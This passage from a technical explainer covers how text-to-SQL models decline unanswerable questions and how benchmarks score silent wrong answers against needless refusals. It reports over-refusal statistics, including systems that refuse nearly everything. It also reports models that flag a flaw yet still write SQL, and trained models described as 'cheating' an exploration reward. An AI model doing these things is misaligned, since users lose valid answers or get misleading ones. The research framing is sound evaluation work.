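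A JSON reply can fail because it is malformed or because a field has the wrong type. For example, `"null"` in quotation marks is text, and a program that tests only for a true null will send the word to the database. Such faults are now rare. Lin and colleagues excluded 145 of 57,600 replies to flawed questions as malformed, or about 0.25%. In *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the model once more after a malformed reply and counted a second failure as an abstention. A more common fault is valid JSON whose fields contradict each other.

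With tool calls, the developer describes functions that the model may call, such as `run_query` and `decline`. The software can check which function was called without interpreting any text. LangChain's agent queries the database through tools but refuses in ordinary prose, so the software still has to interpret the refusal. Even when a model has both functions, it can refuse in prose or call both. If the software runs each call as it arrives, the user may see the 4% before the model calls `decline`. An agent that explores the data may have good reason to run a query and then decline, so the software should not show the user any results until the model has finished.

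### Leaving room for a refusal

None of these forms works if another part of the system accepts only SQL. LangChain's *How to do query validation as part of SQL question-answering* shows how to have a model check a query for common mistakes, such as mismatched data types, using a prompt that ends with "Output the final SQL query only." If the first model declines the mortality question, the checking model receives `CANNOT_ANSWER` instead of a query, without the question or the schema, and is instructed to reply only with SQL. It passes on the refusal only if it happens to copy the marker unchanged.

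In another version in the guide, the model writes a draft and a corrected query in one reply, and the software keeps whatever follows "Final answer: ". If a refusal lacks that label, the program stops with a Python error because it tries to read the text after a label that isn't there. If the refusal has the label, the program passes it on as if it were a query.

Some software enforces a format while the model is writing, by blocking any text that would break it. If the enforced format requires `sql` to be a string, the model cannot return null, even when instructed to. It has to write a string instead, and in response to a prompt about SQL, that string will usually be a query.

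Models may not use null even when the prompt allows it. The plainest of Lin and colleagues' prompts had the fields `sql` and `reason`, permitted null, and gave no hint that a question might be flawed. With this prompt, the models averaged 0.177 on a scale where 1 means withholding SQL for every flawed question, although they recognized the flaw in about 32% of cases. In roughly one reply in seven, the model described the problem and wrote a query anyway.

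Lin and colleagues include several replies of this kind. When asked how many serious allergies a patient had, GPT-5.4 wrote that the table had no column for severity, then counted all the patient's allergies. When asked how many tweets people would probably post next Wednesday, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that past data could not answer the question, but its query counted the tweets from past Wednesdays and called the result `likely_tweets`. Software that reads only the `sql` field would show that count under `likely_tweets`, much as the hospital's software shows 4% under `one_year_mortality`.

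### When the flag and the query disagree

The `is_valid` field puts the model's objection where software can find it. Lin and colleagues pooled the replies to the two prompts that asked for this flag and compared it with the query field:

| Question | Model's flag | Replies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Invalid | 47,801 | 94.12% abstained completely |
| Flawed | Valid | 9,654 | 99.92% contained SQL |
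| Sound | Invalid | 24,568 | 67.17% contained no SQL |
| Sound | Valid | 33,032 | 99.93% contained SQL |

When the flag and the query field disagree, the model has nearly always flagged the question as invalid and written SQL anyway. This happened in about 2,800 replies to flawed questions and 8,100 replies to sound ones. Software has to read both fields, because a program that reads only the query field would run all of these queries, and one that reads only the flag would occasionally try to run a query that isn't there. It doesn't have to interpret the free text in `reason`, because when models flagged a flawed question as valid, they pointed out the flaw in only about 1% of replies.

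Abstaining is the safest response to a contradictory reply, but it discards some usable queries. LLaMA 4 Maverick labeled "What is the most common first name?" ambiguous, then wrote a workable query that took the first word of each full name. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro flagged a table of tweets as empty, then wrote a query that correctly counted the tweets posted on Wednesdays. About three quarters of the contradictory replies were to answerable questions like these.

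Much of that proportion comes from one of the two prompts, which told the model that every question was flawed, including the sound ones. The other prompt only warned that a question might contain errors. The published averages imply that this milder prompt produced about 2,200 contradictory replies to sound questions and 1,900 to flawed ones. Under the same prompt, 72% of the SQL queries that models wrote for sound questions returned the right result. If the contradictory replies to sound questions were equally accurate, abstaining on all contradictory replies would have withheld about 2,500 wrong answers and 1,600 right ones.

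For a hospital, that might be a good trade-off. But half the questions in the benchmark are flawed, and real users probably ask a smaller share. If one question in ten were flawed and the rates stayed the same, contradictory replies to sound questions would outnumber those to flawed questions by about ten to one. It may then be better to ask the model again before abstaining, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. The choice of model also matters, since under the milder prompt about 21% of LLaMA 4 Maverick's replies to sound questions were contradictory, compared with less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. A developer can measure a model's rate on a few hundred ordinary questions.

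### Reading a reply step by step

For the hospital's fixed phrase, the software could handle each reply like this:

```text
function handle(reply):
    text = reply without surrounding spaces or code-block marks

    if text equals "CANNOT_ANSWER":
        return abstain("declined")
    if text contains "CANNOT_ANSWER":
        return abstain("contradictory")

    query = parse all of text as SQL
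    if parsing fails, or query is not a single SELECT statement:
        return abstain("malformed")

    for each table or column name in query:
        if the database has no such table or column:
            return abstain("unknown name: " + name)

    return result of running query with read-only access
```

For a JSON reply, only the first tests differ. The software abstains if the JSON is malformed, if `is_valid` is anything but true, or if `sql` is null or empty.

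If the model answers the one-year mortality question with only the marker, the text equals `CANNOT_ANSWER`, so the software abstains at the first test without querying the database.

The model might also paraphrase the refusal: "I'm afraid the database only records deaths during surgery, so I can't work out a one-year rate." This reply contains no marker, so neither marker test catches it, but the software still abstains because the reply is not SQL. Abstaining is correct here, but the software cannot distinguish a paraphrased refusal from a garbled query. It should log abstentions for malformed replies separately from those triggered by the marker, since a rise in malformed replies could mean that the model has stopped using the marker.

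The model might also return the marker and then carry on:

```text
CANNOT_ANSWER
The closest available figure is:
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN mortality_status = 'deceased'
                        THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM surgery_records
WHERE procedure_name = 'heart transplant';
```

The reply contains the marker but does not equal it, so the software treats it as contradictory and abstains. This result depends on the order of the tests. Saxer and colleagues describe a pipeline that first tries to extract a query and looks for the phrase "unanswerable question" only if it finds none. That pipeline would extract the SQL from this reply and run it, and the user would see 4%.

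Parsing the whole reply is deliberately strict. If the model writes "Here is the query:" above correct SQL, the software abstains, which is a false refusal. Saxer and colleagues' follow-up prompt, which asks for either a query or the marker, is a simple remedy. A developer could also let the software remove an introductory line, as long as it tests for the marker first.

Read-only access matters because the software runs code that nobody has reviewed. Liu and colleagues opened their databases in read-only mode, so a faulty query could return a wrong number but could not delete a row.

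### Checking names against the catalogue

Database systems keep a catalogue, a list of their own tables and columns that software can query like any other data. Software can compare a query with the catalogue to catch invented names before the query runs. The database would normally reject these names, but the check lets the software abstain with a precise explanation, such as "`patients` has no column `death_date`", instead of showing a database error.

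The check also closes a gap in SQLite. LangChain's validation guide uses a SQLite database and tells the model to put every column name in double quotes. If no column has the quoted name, SQLite by default treats it as ordinary text. A model asked how many patients have died could write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients WHERE "death_date" IS NOT NULL;
```

The hospital database has no "death_date" column, but the query still runs because the database treats the quoted name as text. That text is never null, so the query counts every patient, living or dead. A check that looks up quoted names would stop this query.

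In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) measured how often a model invents names when it cannot see the schema. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 500 questions about a standard test database of customers, orders and suppliers. Without a schema in the prompt, 488 queries failed to execute. The researchers examined 50 of these failures by hand. In 41, the model invented a table or column, such as a table called `ORDERS_SUMMARY`. In seven, it looked for a real column in the wrong table, and in two, it used the syntax of a different database system.

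Their remedy puts the relevant part of the schema in the prompt and then checks the model's query in these steps:

1. When the software starts, it copies all table and column names from the catalogue of the Oracle database into memory.
2. It works out which table each abbreviation in the query stands for. In `FROM ORDERS O`, the letter `O` stands for `ORDERS`.
3. It looks up each reference, such as `O.ORDERDATE`, in the list of columns for that table.
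4. If the column is missing, it tries to repair the name. Columns in this database begin with a table prefix, so it changes `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE`. It also accepts any column whose name ends in an underscore followed by the missing name.
5. If no repair fits, it sends the model a list of the invalid references and the columns that do exist, and asks for a new query. It does this at most twice.

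With this system, 487 of the 500 queries ran and 313 returned the right result. Of those 313, 22 depended on an automatic repair and 15 on a new attempt by the model.

All 500 questions had answers, so repairing names made sense. For unanswerable questions, the repairs are risky. If a user asks when each patient last visited the hospital and the model invents the column `p.date`, the rule about endings would change it to `p.birth_date`, and the user would get a list of birth dates. Sending the model a list of valid columns carries the same risk as Saxer and colleagues' repair loop, since `mortality_status` would be on the list. The hospital's software should therefore stop after the lookup and abstain, or offer the marker again when it prompts the model for a new query.

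The lookup can miss invented names because Mishra and colleagues find table names and abbreviations with simple text patterns instead of a full SQL parser. They acknowledge that the check skips any reference whose table it cannot identify, which often happens in nested queries. Their pattern also expects the abbreviation right after the table name, as Oracle requires. A query for the hospital's SQLite database might contain `patients AS p`. The pattern would mistake `AS` for the abbreviation, so the check would find no table for `p` and skip `p.death_date`, the kind of name it should catch. Software for another database needs a parser for that database's version of SQL.

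The copy of the catalogue can also go out of date, since Mishra and colleagues' software reads the catalogue only at startup. If the hospital added a `death_date` column, the check would reject correct queries that use it until somebody restarted the software.

### A real column passes every test

Suppose the model answers the one-year mortality question with the same query as above, but without the marker or the line of explanation. The text parses as a single SELECT statement, and the table `surgery_records` and the columns `mortality_status` and `procedure_name` all exist, so the software runs the query and shows 4%.

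Claude Sonnet 4.6's query for the allergy question from *PremiseSQL* would also pass a check against the catalogue. The query searches the `DESCRIPTION` column for the words "serious" and "severe". Like the database's own check, the catalogue check confirms only that the column exists, and nothing in the schema indicates that the column records how severe an allergy is.

Mishra and colleagues' results show how many errors can remain once the model no longer invents names. On 500 questions without a schema, 12 queries ran and 11 were right, leaving one silent wrong answer. With a hand-written description of the schema in the prompt, 475 ran and 310 were right, leaving 165 silent wrong answers. The full system left 174. The schema made the model far more useful, but it also replaced many visible errors with silent wrong answers.

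These 174 queries used real names but had faulty logic, such as grouping rows incorrectly or leaving out a condition. The model got one more attempt, for which the software compared each result with the known right answer and told the model when they differed. The researchers report that this corrected none of the 174. A hospital would have no right answer to compare with.

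## When the model sees only part of the database

A model decides whether to return `CANNOT_ANSWER` based on the schema in its prompt, which may be only part of the database's schema. The hospital database's three tables easily fit in a prompt, so the model sees the full schema. Company databases are often much larger. Those in Spider 2.0, a benchmark drawn from industrial applications, average more than 800 columns. Many systems therefore use schema linking, which selects the tables and columns that seem relevant to the question and leaves the rest out of the prompt.

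### Hiding a table

Suppose the hospital starts checking on patients a year after surgery and stores the results in a fourth table:

```sql
-- One row per operation, filled in twelve months later
CREATE TABLE follow_up (
  record_id    INTEGER REFERENCES surgery_records (record_id),
  check_date   DATE,
  outcome      TEXT      -- 'D' if the patient had died by then, otherwise 'A'
);
```

The one-year mortality question is now answerable, because a query can join `follow_up` to `surgery_records` and count the rows marked "D". With the thirty later deaths assumed earlier, the query returns 16%.

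Now add a linker. One of the simplest comes from Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, and works in three steps:

1. Split all table and column names into words, so that `mortality_status` becomes "mortality" and "status".
2. Keep each table that shares at least one word with the question. If no table does, keep them all.
3. Write only the kept tables into the prompt.

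The question contains the words "patients" and "mortality", so the linker keeps `patients` and `surgery_records`. It drops `follow_up` because the question doesn't contain "follow", "record", "check" or "outcome". If the prompt includes a comment that `mortality_status` leaves out later deaths, a careful model returns `CANNOT_ANSWER`. That is the right reply to this prompt, but it is a false refusal because the hospital has the figure. Without the comment, the model will probably write the same query as before, and the user will see 4%.

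More advanced linkers can make the same mistake. Some have a model draft a query from the full schema, then keep only the columns in the draft. If the draft uses `mortality_status`, the linker drops `follow_up` again. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) also searches the stored values, which would connect "heart transplant" to `surgery_records` but would not connect anything in the question to "D" or "A".

Linking can also make a truly unanswerable question harder to recognize. A linker selects columns that resemble the question, so it tends to keep misleading ones like `mortality_status`.

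### How often linkers drop something

Researchers measure this with strict recall, the share of questions for which the linker keeps everything the reference query uses. Most figures come from BIRD, a benchmark with 1,534 development questions about 11 databases. *The Death of Schema Linking?* (Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods on a tenth of those questions. *EviLink* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including its own, and also tested them on 517 questions from Spider 2.0.

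| Test | Methods | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|
| Maamari and colleagues, BIRD, columns | 4 | 77% to 90% |
| Beskorovainyi, BIRD, tables only | 2 | 87% and 92% |
| Zheng and colleagues, BIRD, columns | 8 | 20% to 99% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Spider 2.0, columns | 8 | 40% to 93% |

A linker's average failure rate can understate how often it fails when it has tables to remove. Beskorovainyi's better linker keeps the six tables closest in meaning to the question, and five of the BIRD databases have six or fewer, so it removed nothing for 652 questions. All of its roughly 128 failures were among the other 882 questions, a rate of about one in seven.

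Recall also falls as databases grow. In *AutoLink*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that on databases with more than 3,000 columns, recall fell below 40% for every method they tested except their own, which stayed near 90%. Their method has a model search the schema step by step.

A dropped column does not always make a question unanswerable, because another query may work without it. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) describes a question about the cards in a certain set. Its linker kept the set code in the `cards` table but dropped the copy in another table. The reference query used the dropped copy, so strict recall counts this as a failure, although `cards` alone could have supplied the answer. None of these studies reports how many dropped tables led to refusals and how many to wrong queries.

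### The case for showing everything

Maamari and colleagues argued in 2024 that systems should skip linking whenever the schema fits in the prompt. They gave twelve models all the columns they needed, mixed with varying numbers of irrelevant ones. The models that were best at writing SQL were the least affected by the irrelevant columns. With real linkers, which sometimes dropped a needed column, strong models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate, while weak ones such as Llama 3.1 8B still improved. In the full system, built on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, adding a linker that chose tables and then columns lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 62.6%, a difference of only about seven questions on the small test set.

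Beskorovainyi's larger test supports the same conclusion and extends it to weaker models. Linking did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the seven open models, including small ones, and the word-matching linker lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.

Other researchers still favour pruning. *ProSPy* (2026) argues that too many irrelevant tables interfere with a model's reasoning, and *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) reports a method that keeps about 92% of the needed columns while removing most of the others. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, however, losing needed columns hurt accuracy more than keeping extra ones. On BIRD, the linker with 20% strict recall led to 29% accuracy. A linker that kept nearly all the needed columns and many unneeded ones led to 65.5%, less than a percentage point below the best result.

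All these comparisons measure accuracy on answerable questions. If the model may also decline, the case for the full schema is stronger, since the model cannot tell a pruned column from one the database never had. When the schema is too large, the software could at least show the names of all the tables, as AutoLink does, and list columns only for the likely ones. It could also repeat the question with other parts of the schema whenever the model declines. That would catch the false refusal in the hospital example but not the 4%, because there the model wrote a query instead of declining.

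### Values that the schema does not show

Not even the complete schema can reveal a missing value, such as the hand transplants in the earlier example. Sample rows show the model how entries are written, but they cannot show that a value is absent from the rest of the table. For that, the software or the model has to run a lookup query:

```sql
SELECT procedure_name, COUNT(*), MIN(surgery_date), MAX(surgery_date)
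FROM surgery_records
WHERE LOWER(procedure_name) LIKE '%transplant%'
GROUP BY procedure_name;
```

The query that counts hand transplants in 2025 may return zero because the hospital performed none or because staff enter the operation under another name. If the lookup returns "upper limb transplant", the query searched for the wrong words. Differences can also be much smaller. Habibollah and Rafiei give the example of a query that needs "OWNER" when the question has "owner". They also found that the reference queries for about 7% of Spider's development questions return nothing, which they blame on missing values and stray formatting such as trailing spaces.

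The data may also never have reached the database. For example, a partner clinic may perform the hand transplants and keep its own records. The lookup then returns the same result as for a true zero, so the model can learn that the question is unanswerable only from a comment such as "operations at the main site only". The dates in the lookup can also suggest that the table doesn't cover the period in question. If the earliest operation in the table is from 2012, a count of zero for 1995 is little evidence that no operations took place that year.

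### Searching the schema with tools

Some systems show the model no schema at the start and let it look up what it needs. In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to do this in four phases. In the Explore phase, the model queries the database for table names, column definitions and sample values. In Propose, it commits to the tables and columns it has verified. In Generate, it writes and runs a query, and in Confirm, it submits the final SQL. It can return to an earlier phase at any point.

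Exploring a database can reveal values that its schema doesn't show. One BIRD question asks for the phone numbers of charter schools with direct funding. While exploring, the model looked at the funding column, found the entry "Directly funded" and filtered on it. When given the whole schema at the start, the same model skipped this lookup and listed charter schools regardless of funding. Across all of BIRD, though, the trained models were about equally accurate either way.

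For a model that searches, "not in the schema" only means that it has not found the data so far. On the one-year mortality question, it might search for column names containing "mortality", find `mortality_status`, and never open `follow_up`. When Jian and colleagues gave the four-phase instructions to three large general models without training them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly skipped exploration, averaging 1.7 rounds per question. GLM-5.1 averaged 9.7 rounds, many of them unproductive, and reached a valid final answer within 15 rounds on only 73% of questions. Its accuracy was 47% when it had to explore and 63% when it had the whole schema.

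What the agent finds also depends on when the search ends. AutoLink's agent can test whether it has found enough of the schema by running a query that tries to answer the question. An error suggests that something is missing, while success may mean that the schema is complete. For the one-year question, the query on `mortality_status` runs without an error, so the agent would be more likely to stop. The search also ends after ten rounds, even if the agent hasn't found everything.

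Since the software runs every lookup, it can record which parts of the database the model has looked up. The hospital's software could then accept `CANNOT_ANSWER` only after the model had opened all four table definitions. Some of Jian and colleagues' models, trained without the usual first stage, learned to do something similar by fetching every table and column in their first turn. The researchers had not intended this and treat it as cheating, because they wanted the models to explore selectively, but it is a good way to search before declining to answer.

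TRUST-SQL's tests have no category of unanswerable questions, and its instructions give the model no way to decline. If a table or column is missing, the model must go back to exploring or proposing, and the final answer may contain only SQL. Training also favoured guesses. A correct query earned 1.0 points, a wrong query that ran earned 0.2, and a query that failed earned nothing. Following the format, which required all four phases, added 0.1. A wrong query that ran could therefore earn 0.3, while a model that stopped to report missing data would have earned nothing. This seems likely to make the trained models guess more on unanswerable questions, but the effect is untested.

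Permissions can also limit a search. ClickHouse, a database company, offers an assistant that can list databases and tables, read table definitions and run queries, with the same permissions as the user's own connection. If the hospital's database worked this way and an administrator had no access to the `follow_up` table, the assistant couldn't read it either. The data would exist, but the administrator would need to ask a colleague for them.

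### Repair prompts that treat an empty result as a mistake

Repair loops that respond only to database errors miss most mistakes. After one such loop, Beskorovainyi's best model still got 672 questions wrong, and for 640 of them the query ran without an error. Some developers therefore also treat an empty result as a sign that something is wrong.

*MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different follow-up prompt for each kind of result. If the query succeeds, the model receives the first rows. If the query returns a null value, no rows or a count of zero, the prompt asks the model to consider possible problems and "adjust your answer to return valid results". For nulls, the prompt suggests another line of reasoning and warns against filtering out the nulls just to get a result. For empty results, it suggests checking the format of values, searching more loosely for similar entries,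 and making sure the joined columns match. The model has up to six rounds.

This is good advice when the query itself is wrong. In one example from Wang, Li and colleagues, a query searches for school number "40" but the database stores "0040". The follow-up prompts and related changes raised accuracy on BIRD by 1.7 percentage points when the system wrote one query per question.

The wording still pushes the model away from declining. It presents an empty result as something to fix, and neither prompt includes the possibility that zero is correct or that the data doesn't exist. Suppose the hospital adds a `death_date` column to `patients` but nobody has filled it in. A user asks when a heart transplant patient last died, and the query returns null. Because its instructions are to try another line of reasoning, the model may use `mortality_status` and return the date of the last death during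 surgery. For the hand transplants, a looser search for "hand" might find "hand fracture repair". The model is instructed to pick the value that best matches the user's intent, so a careful model would reject that value, but it has no instruction for what to do when no value matches.

BIRD can hardly reveal this problem, because its reference queries return a non-empty result for 99.87% of the development questions, according to Habibollah and Rafiei. An empty result there nearly always means a mistake. Wang, Li and colleagues also found some unanswerable questions in BIRD, but in their corrected version they replaced these with the closest answerable questions, which removed cases where declining would have been right. They did not measure refusals, so it is unknown how strong the push to answer is.

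A safer follow-up prompt for the hospital would keep the useful advice and allow the other explanations:

```text
The query found no matching data. Look up how the table writes the value
and which dates it covers. Then do one of the following:
- If the table writes the value differently, correct the query.
- If the table covers these cases and has no match, keep the query.
- If the database does not record this information, reply CANNOT_ANSWER.
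```

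## Counting silent wrong answers against needless refusals

A hospital that adds an error marker to its prompt needs to know whether the marker helps. Developers of text-to-SQL systems usually measure execution accuracy, the share of questions whose generated query returns the same result as a reference query. Unanswerable questions have no reference query, so this measure cannot include them. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which describes an agent for business data, notes that metrics based on matching queries or results cannot score roughly half of its test tasks, because those tasks call for a clarification or a refusal.

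When a test has only answerable questions, marking a question as unanswerable is always wrong and can never raise the score. A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions.

Suppose the hospital tries three systems on 100 questions, of which its database can answer 80:

| | Always writes a query | May return the marker | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
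| Answerable: right result | 72 | 68 | 0 |
| Answerable: wrong result | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Answerable: false refusal | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Unanswerable: wrong result | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| **Execution accuracy** | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| **Unanswerable questions detected** | 0% | 85% | 100% |

The first system scores highest on execution accuracy but gives 28 silent wrong answers. Detection is highest for the third, which answers no questions. Most people would choose the second system, but it scores highest on neither measure.

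### The reliability score

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, a benchmark from the Korean university KAIST, combined both kinds of question in one reliability score. Each question earns points as follows:

| | Correct query | Wrong query | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | +1 | −c | 0 |
| **Unanswerable question** | (impossible) | −c | +1 |

The score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100. The penalty c is the number of right answers that one wrong query cancels. Lee and colleagues set c to 0, 10, or N, where N is the number of questions in the test. With c = N, a single wrong query makes the total negative even if everything else is right.

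The hospital's three systems score:

| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes a query | 72 | 44 | −208 |
| May return the marker | 85 | 78 | 15 |
| Refuses everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The system with the marker wins easily at c = 0 and c = 1. At c = 10, its seven wrong results subtract 70 points, and it scores below the system that refuses everything. The score for refusing everything equals the share of unanswerable questions, whatever the penalty, so it is the natural baseline. Zero is too low a threshold for deployment, because a system that never answers scores above it. Lee and colleagues suggest this threshold because they take a positive score to mean that a system does more good than harm.

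### When a system should answer

The score also implies a rule for each question. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, and q the chance that the system's query is correct. A query on an unanswerable question is never correct, so q is at most 1 − u.

- Showing the result earns 1 with chance q and −c otherwise, or q − c(1 − q) on average.
- Abstaining earns 1 with chance u and 0 otherwise, or u on average.

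Showing the result is better when q − c(1 − q) > u. Collecting the terms in q gives:

q > (u + c) / (1 + c)

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the same threshold in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. They trace it to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for deciding when a classifier should decline to classify.

A question about hip replacements might have a 5% chance of being unanswerable. With c = 10, the threshold for q is 10.05/11, or 91.4%. If the model gets 97% of answerable questions of this kind right, q is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.2%, and the system should answer. If the model gets only 95% right, q falls to 90.3% and the system should abstain, because showing the result would lose 0.07 points on average and abstaining would gain 0.05.

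A perfect SQL writer still has to abstain sometimes. Its queries are correct whenever the question is answerable, so q = 1 − u. Substituting this into the rule gives:

u < 1 / (c + 2)

At c = 10, the limit is 1/12, or about 8.3%. If the question has a 9% chance of being unanswerable, a perfect writer averages 0.91 − 0.90 = 0.01 points by answering and 0.09 by abstaining.

| Penalty c | Lowest q for answering if the question is certainly answerable | Highest u at which a perfect SQL writer should answer |
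|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Better SQL cannot make up for failing to recognize unanswerable questions. If 20% of questions are unanswerable and each wrong answer loses c = 10 points, a model that writes perfect SQL but answers every question scores 80 − 200 = −120, while a model that refuses every question scores 20.

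The middle column is the simpler threshold c/(1 + c). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same relation to set the penalty from the threshold. It proposes that tests state a confidence threshold for answering and a matching penalty for errors, such as 90% and a penalty of 9. It also pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, although the formula gives 3. Without a stated threshold, a model cannot determine whether the test rewards a guess that is 80% likely to be right.

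The rule's accuracy depends on the estimates of u and q. A fixed marker provides neither estimate, because the model returns either the marker or a query, without a probability. Any threshold the model applies is implicit in its training and in the wording of the prompt.

### TrustSQL and the system that refuses everything

Lee and colleagues built their test from four existing collections of questions: ATIS (flights), Advising (university courses), EHRSQL (hospital records) and Spider (many subjects). In the July 2024 version, the test sets contain 2,470 answerable questions and as many unanswerable ones. The researchers wrote most of the unanswerable questions by hand and used GPT-4 to help with the rest and with the checking. For many of these questions, they invented columns that a database might have had, rather than deleting existing ones. Some invented columns resemble real ones, and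 questions about these are the benchmark's closest match to the one-year mortality question. Others fit the database's subject or are unrelated to it. The remaining unanswerable questions require outside knowledge or something SQL cannot do. The training data contains no unanswerable questions, because in real use they would be unexpected.

The July version compares 14 methods. Some of the results, as ranges across the four collections, are:

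| Method | c = 0 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 50 | 50 |
| Prompt with examples of refusals | 67 to 73 | −265 to −190 |
| Filter the questions, then write SQL | 67 to 89 | −127 to −3 |
| Filter the questions, write SQL, then check it | 55 to 68 | −42 to 51 |
| Vote among several generated queries | 51 to 73 | 30 to 45 |

The prompt with examples of refusals is the closest of these to the hospital's error marker. It looks respectable at c = 0, but the gap between its two scores means it produced a wrong query for 26% to 33% of all questions. These results come from models of 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do better, but they still show how many wrong queries a test without a penalty can miss.

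The first version of TrustSQL, from March 2024, reported that no method beat refusing everything once wrong queries carried a penalty. The best attempt, a vote among queries, scored 49.8 on the Advising data at c = 10, where refusing everything scored 50.0.

The July version no longer strictly supports that finding, since two methods beat the baseline at c = 10. One, which filters questions and then checks the SQL, scored 51.4 on ATIS. Its scores at the three penalties imply that it wrote three wrong queries and refused 430 of the 476 answerable questions. The other, a small model with a filter for unfamiliar inputs, scored 50.1 on Spider. Its score is the same at every penalty, so it made no mistakes. But 50.1% of 1,054 questions is 528, one more than the number of unanswerable questions, so it answered one question correctly and refused the rest. The 2024 finding still holds in substance,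 because both methods beat total refusal by refusing nearly every question.

### The EHRSQL 2024 shared task

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a competition on hospital records run by part of the same group. The database was the public demo version of MIMIC-IV, which contains anonymized records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Teams received 5,124 questions for training and 1,163 for validation. About 9% of the training questions were unanswerable, compared with 20% (233) of the 1,167 test questions. The organizers ranked teams by their reliability score on the test set at c = 10.

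The published scores also show how each system failed. Raising c from 0 to 10 subtracts 10 points for each wrong query, which is about 0.86 on the final scale when averaged over 1,167 questions. The winner's score dropped by 6.85, so it wrote eight wrong queries. The questions that earned neither a point nor a penalty must be false refusals.

| Team | c = 0 | c = 10 | Wrong queries | False refusals (of 934) |
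|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.17 | 81.32 | 8 | 130 |
| PromptMind | 82.60 | 74.89 | 9 | 194 |
| ProbGate | 81.92 | 74.21 | 9 | 202 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.07 | 59.21 | 15 | 311 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.89 | 44.04 | 29 | 334 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 66.84 | 43.70 | 27 | 360 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.21 | 36.08 | 20 | 526 |
| TEAM_optimist | about 14 | about −713 | about 850 | about 155 |
| *Refuse everything* | 19.97 | 19.97 | 0 | 934 |

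Seven of the eight teams scored better than they would have by refusing every question, most by a wide margin. Almost no system in TrustSQL did. The eighth team, TEAM_optimist, scored far below that baseline because it wrote wrong queries for nearly three quarters of the questions. Two differences from TrustSQL probably explain much of the other seven teams' success. These teams could train on unanswerable questions, and only a fifth of the test questions were unanswerable, compared with half in TrustSQL. They also didn't rely only on the model to decline. ProbGate, for instance, withheld queries the model generated with low probability.

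About 99% of the winner's roughly 800 queries were correct, but it also refused 130 answerable questions, or one in seven. ProbGate refused more than one in five answerable questions, and Saama refused more than half.

The high scores may partly reflect how the questions were worded. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* (Yang, 2024) showed that simple word patterns can often identify the unanswerable questions in the original EHRSQL dataset. Song and colleagues found the same weakness in their training data, where the unanswerable questions came from about 16 short templates. A word-counting program that saw only the question separated them from the answerable ones almost perfectly. Both studies used the older dataset, so the 2024 test may be less vulnerable to such shortcuts. A team with thousands of training questions could still learn a benchmark's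 phrasing, which would not help with an administrator's question about one-year mortality.

### Newer results on the same data

Later work has used the 2024 questions but mostly left out the penalty. *CBR-to-SQL* (2026), a system that retrieves similar past cases, uses the same training and test questions but does not focus on abstention. *MEDIC* (2024), a broad evaluation of medical language models, reports the reliability score only at c = 0. At that setting, a wrong query is penalized no more than a false refusal, so a model loses nothing by guessing when it is sure a question is answerable. *FastOMOP* (2026), which applies the score to other hospital data, also sets the penalty to zero, but it separately reports how often the system blocked 20 out-of-scope requests and 20 adversarial ones.

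In *M3*, Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that lets general-purpose models look up and query the hospital database. On 100 answerable questions from the 2024 test set, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 right, and gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI that runs on a laptop, got 93. Neither had task-specific training. On 100 unanswerable questions, gpt-oss-20B correctly abstained on 69. The researchers did not test Claude on the unanswerable questions, so its 94% score doesn't measure how often it would silently give wrong answers to them.

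Twelve of gpt-oss-20B's 31 failures were queries that ran on real but unsuitable columns. For example, when asked for the invoice numbers of certain patients, the model returned event numbers labeled as invoice numbers. In another 15, the model answered from general medical knowledge, such as by giving the side effects of a sedative. The last four were requests for clarification and misreadings.

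Al Attrach and colleagues give no reliability score, but their figures allow an estimate. On the test's mix of 80% answerable and 20% unanswerable questions, gpt-oss-20B would score about 88 at c = 0, about the same as the 2024 winner. At c = 10, it would score about −30, while the winner scored 81. gpt-oss-20B writes more correct queries than the winner, but it also makes many more mistakes.

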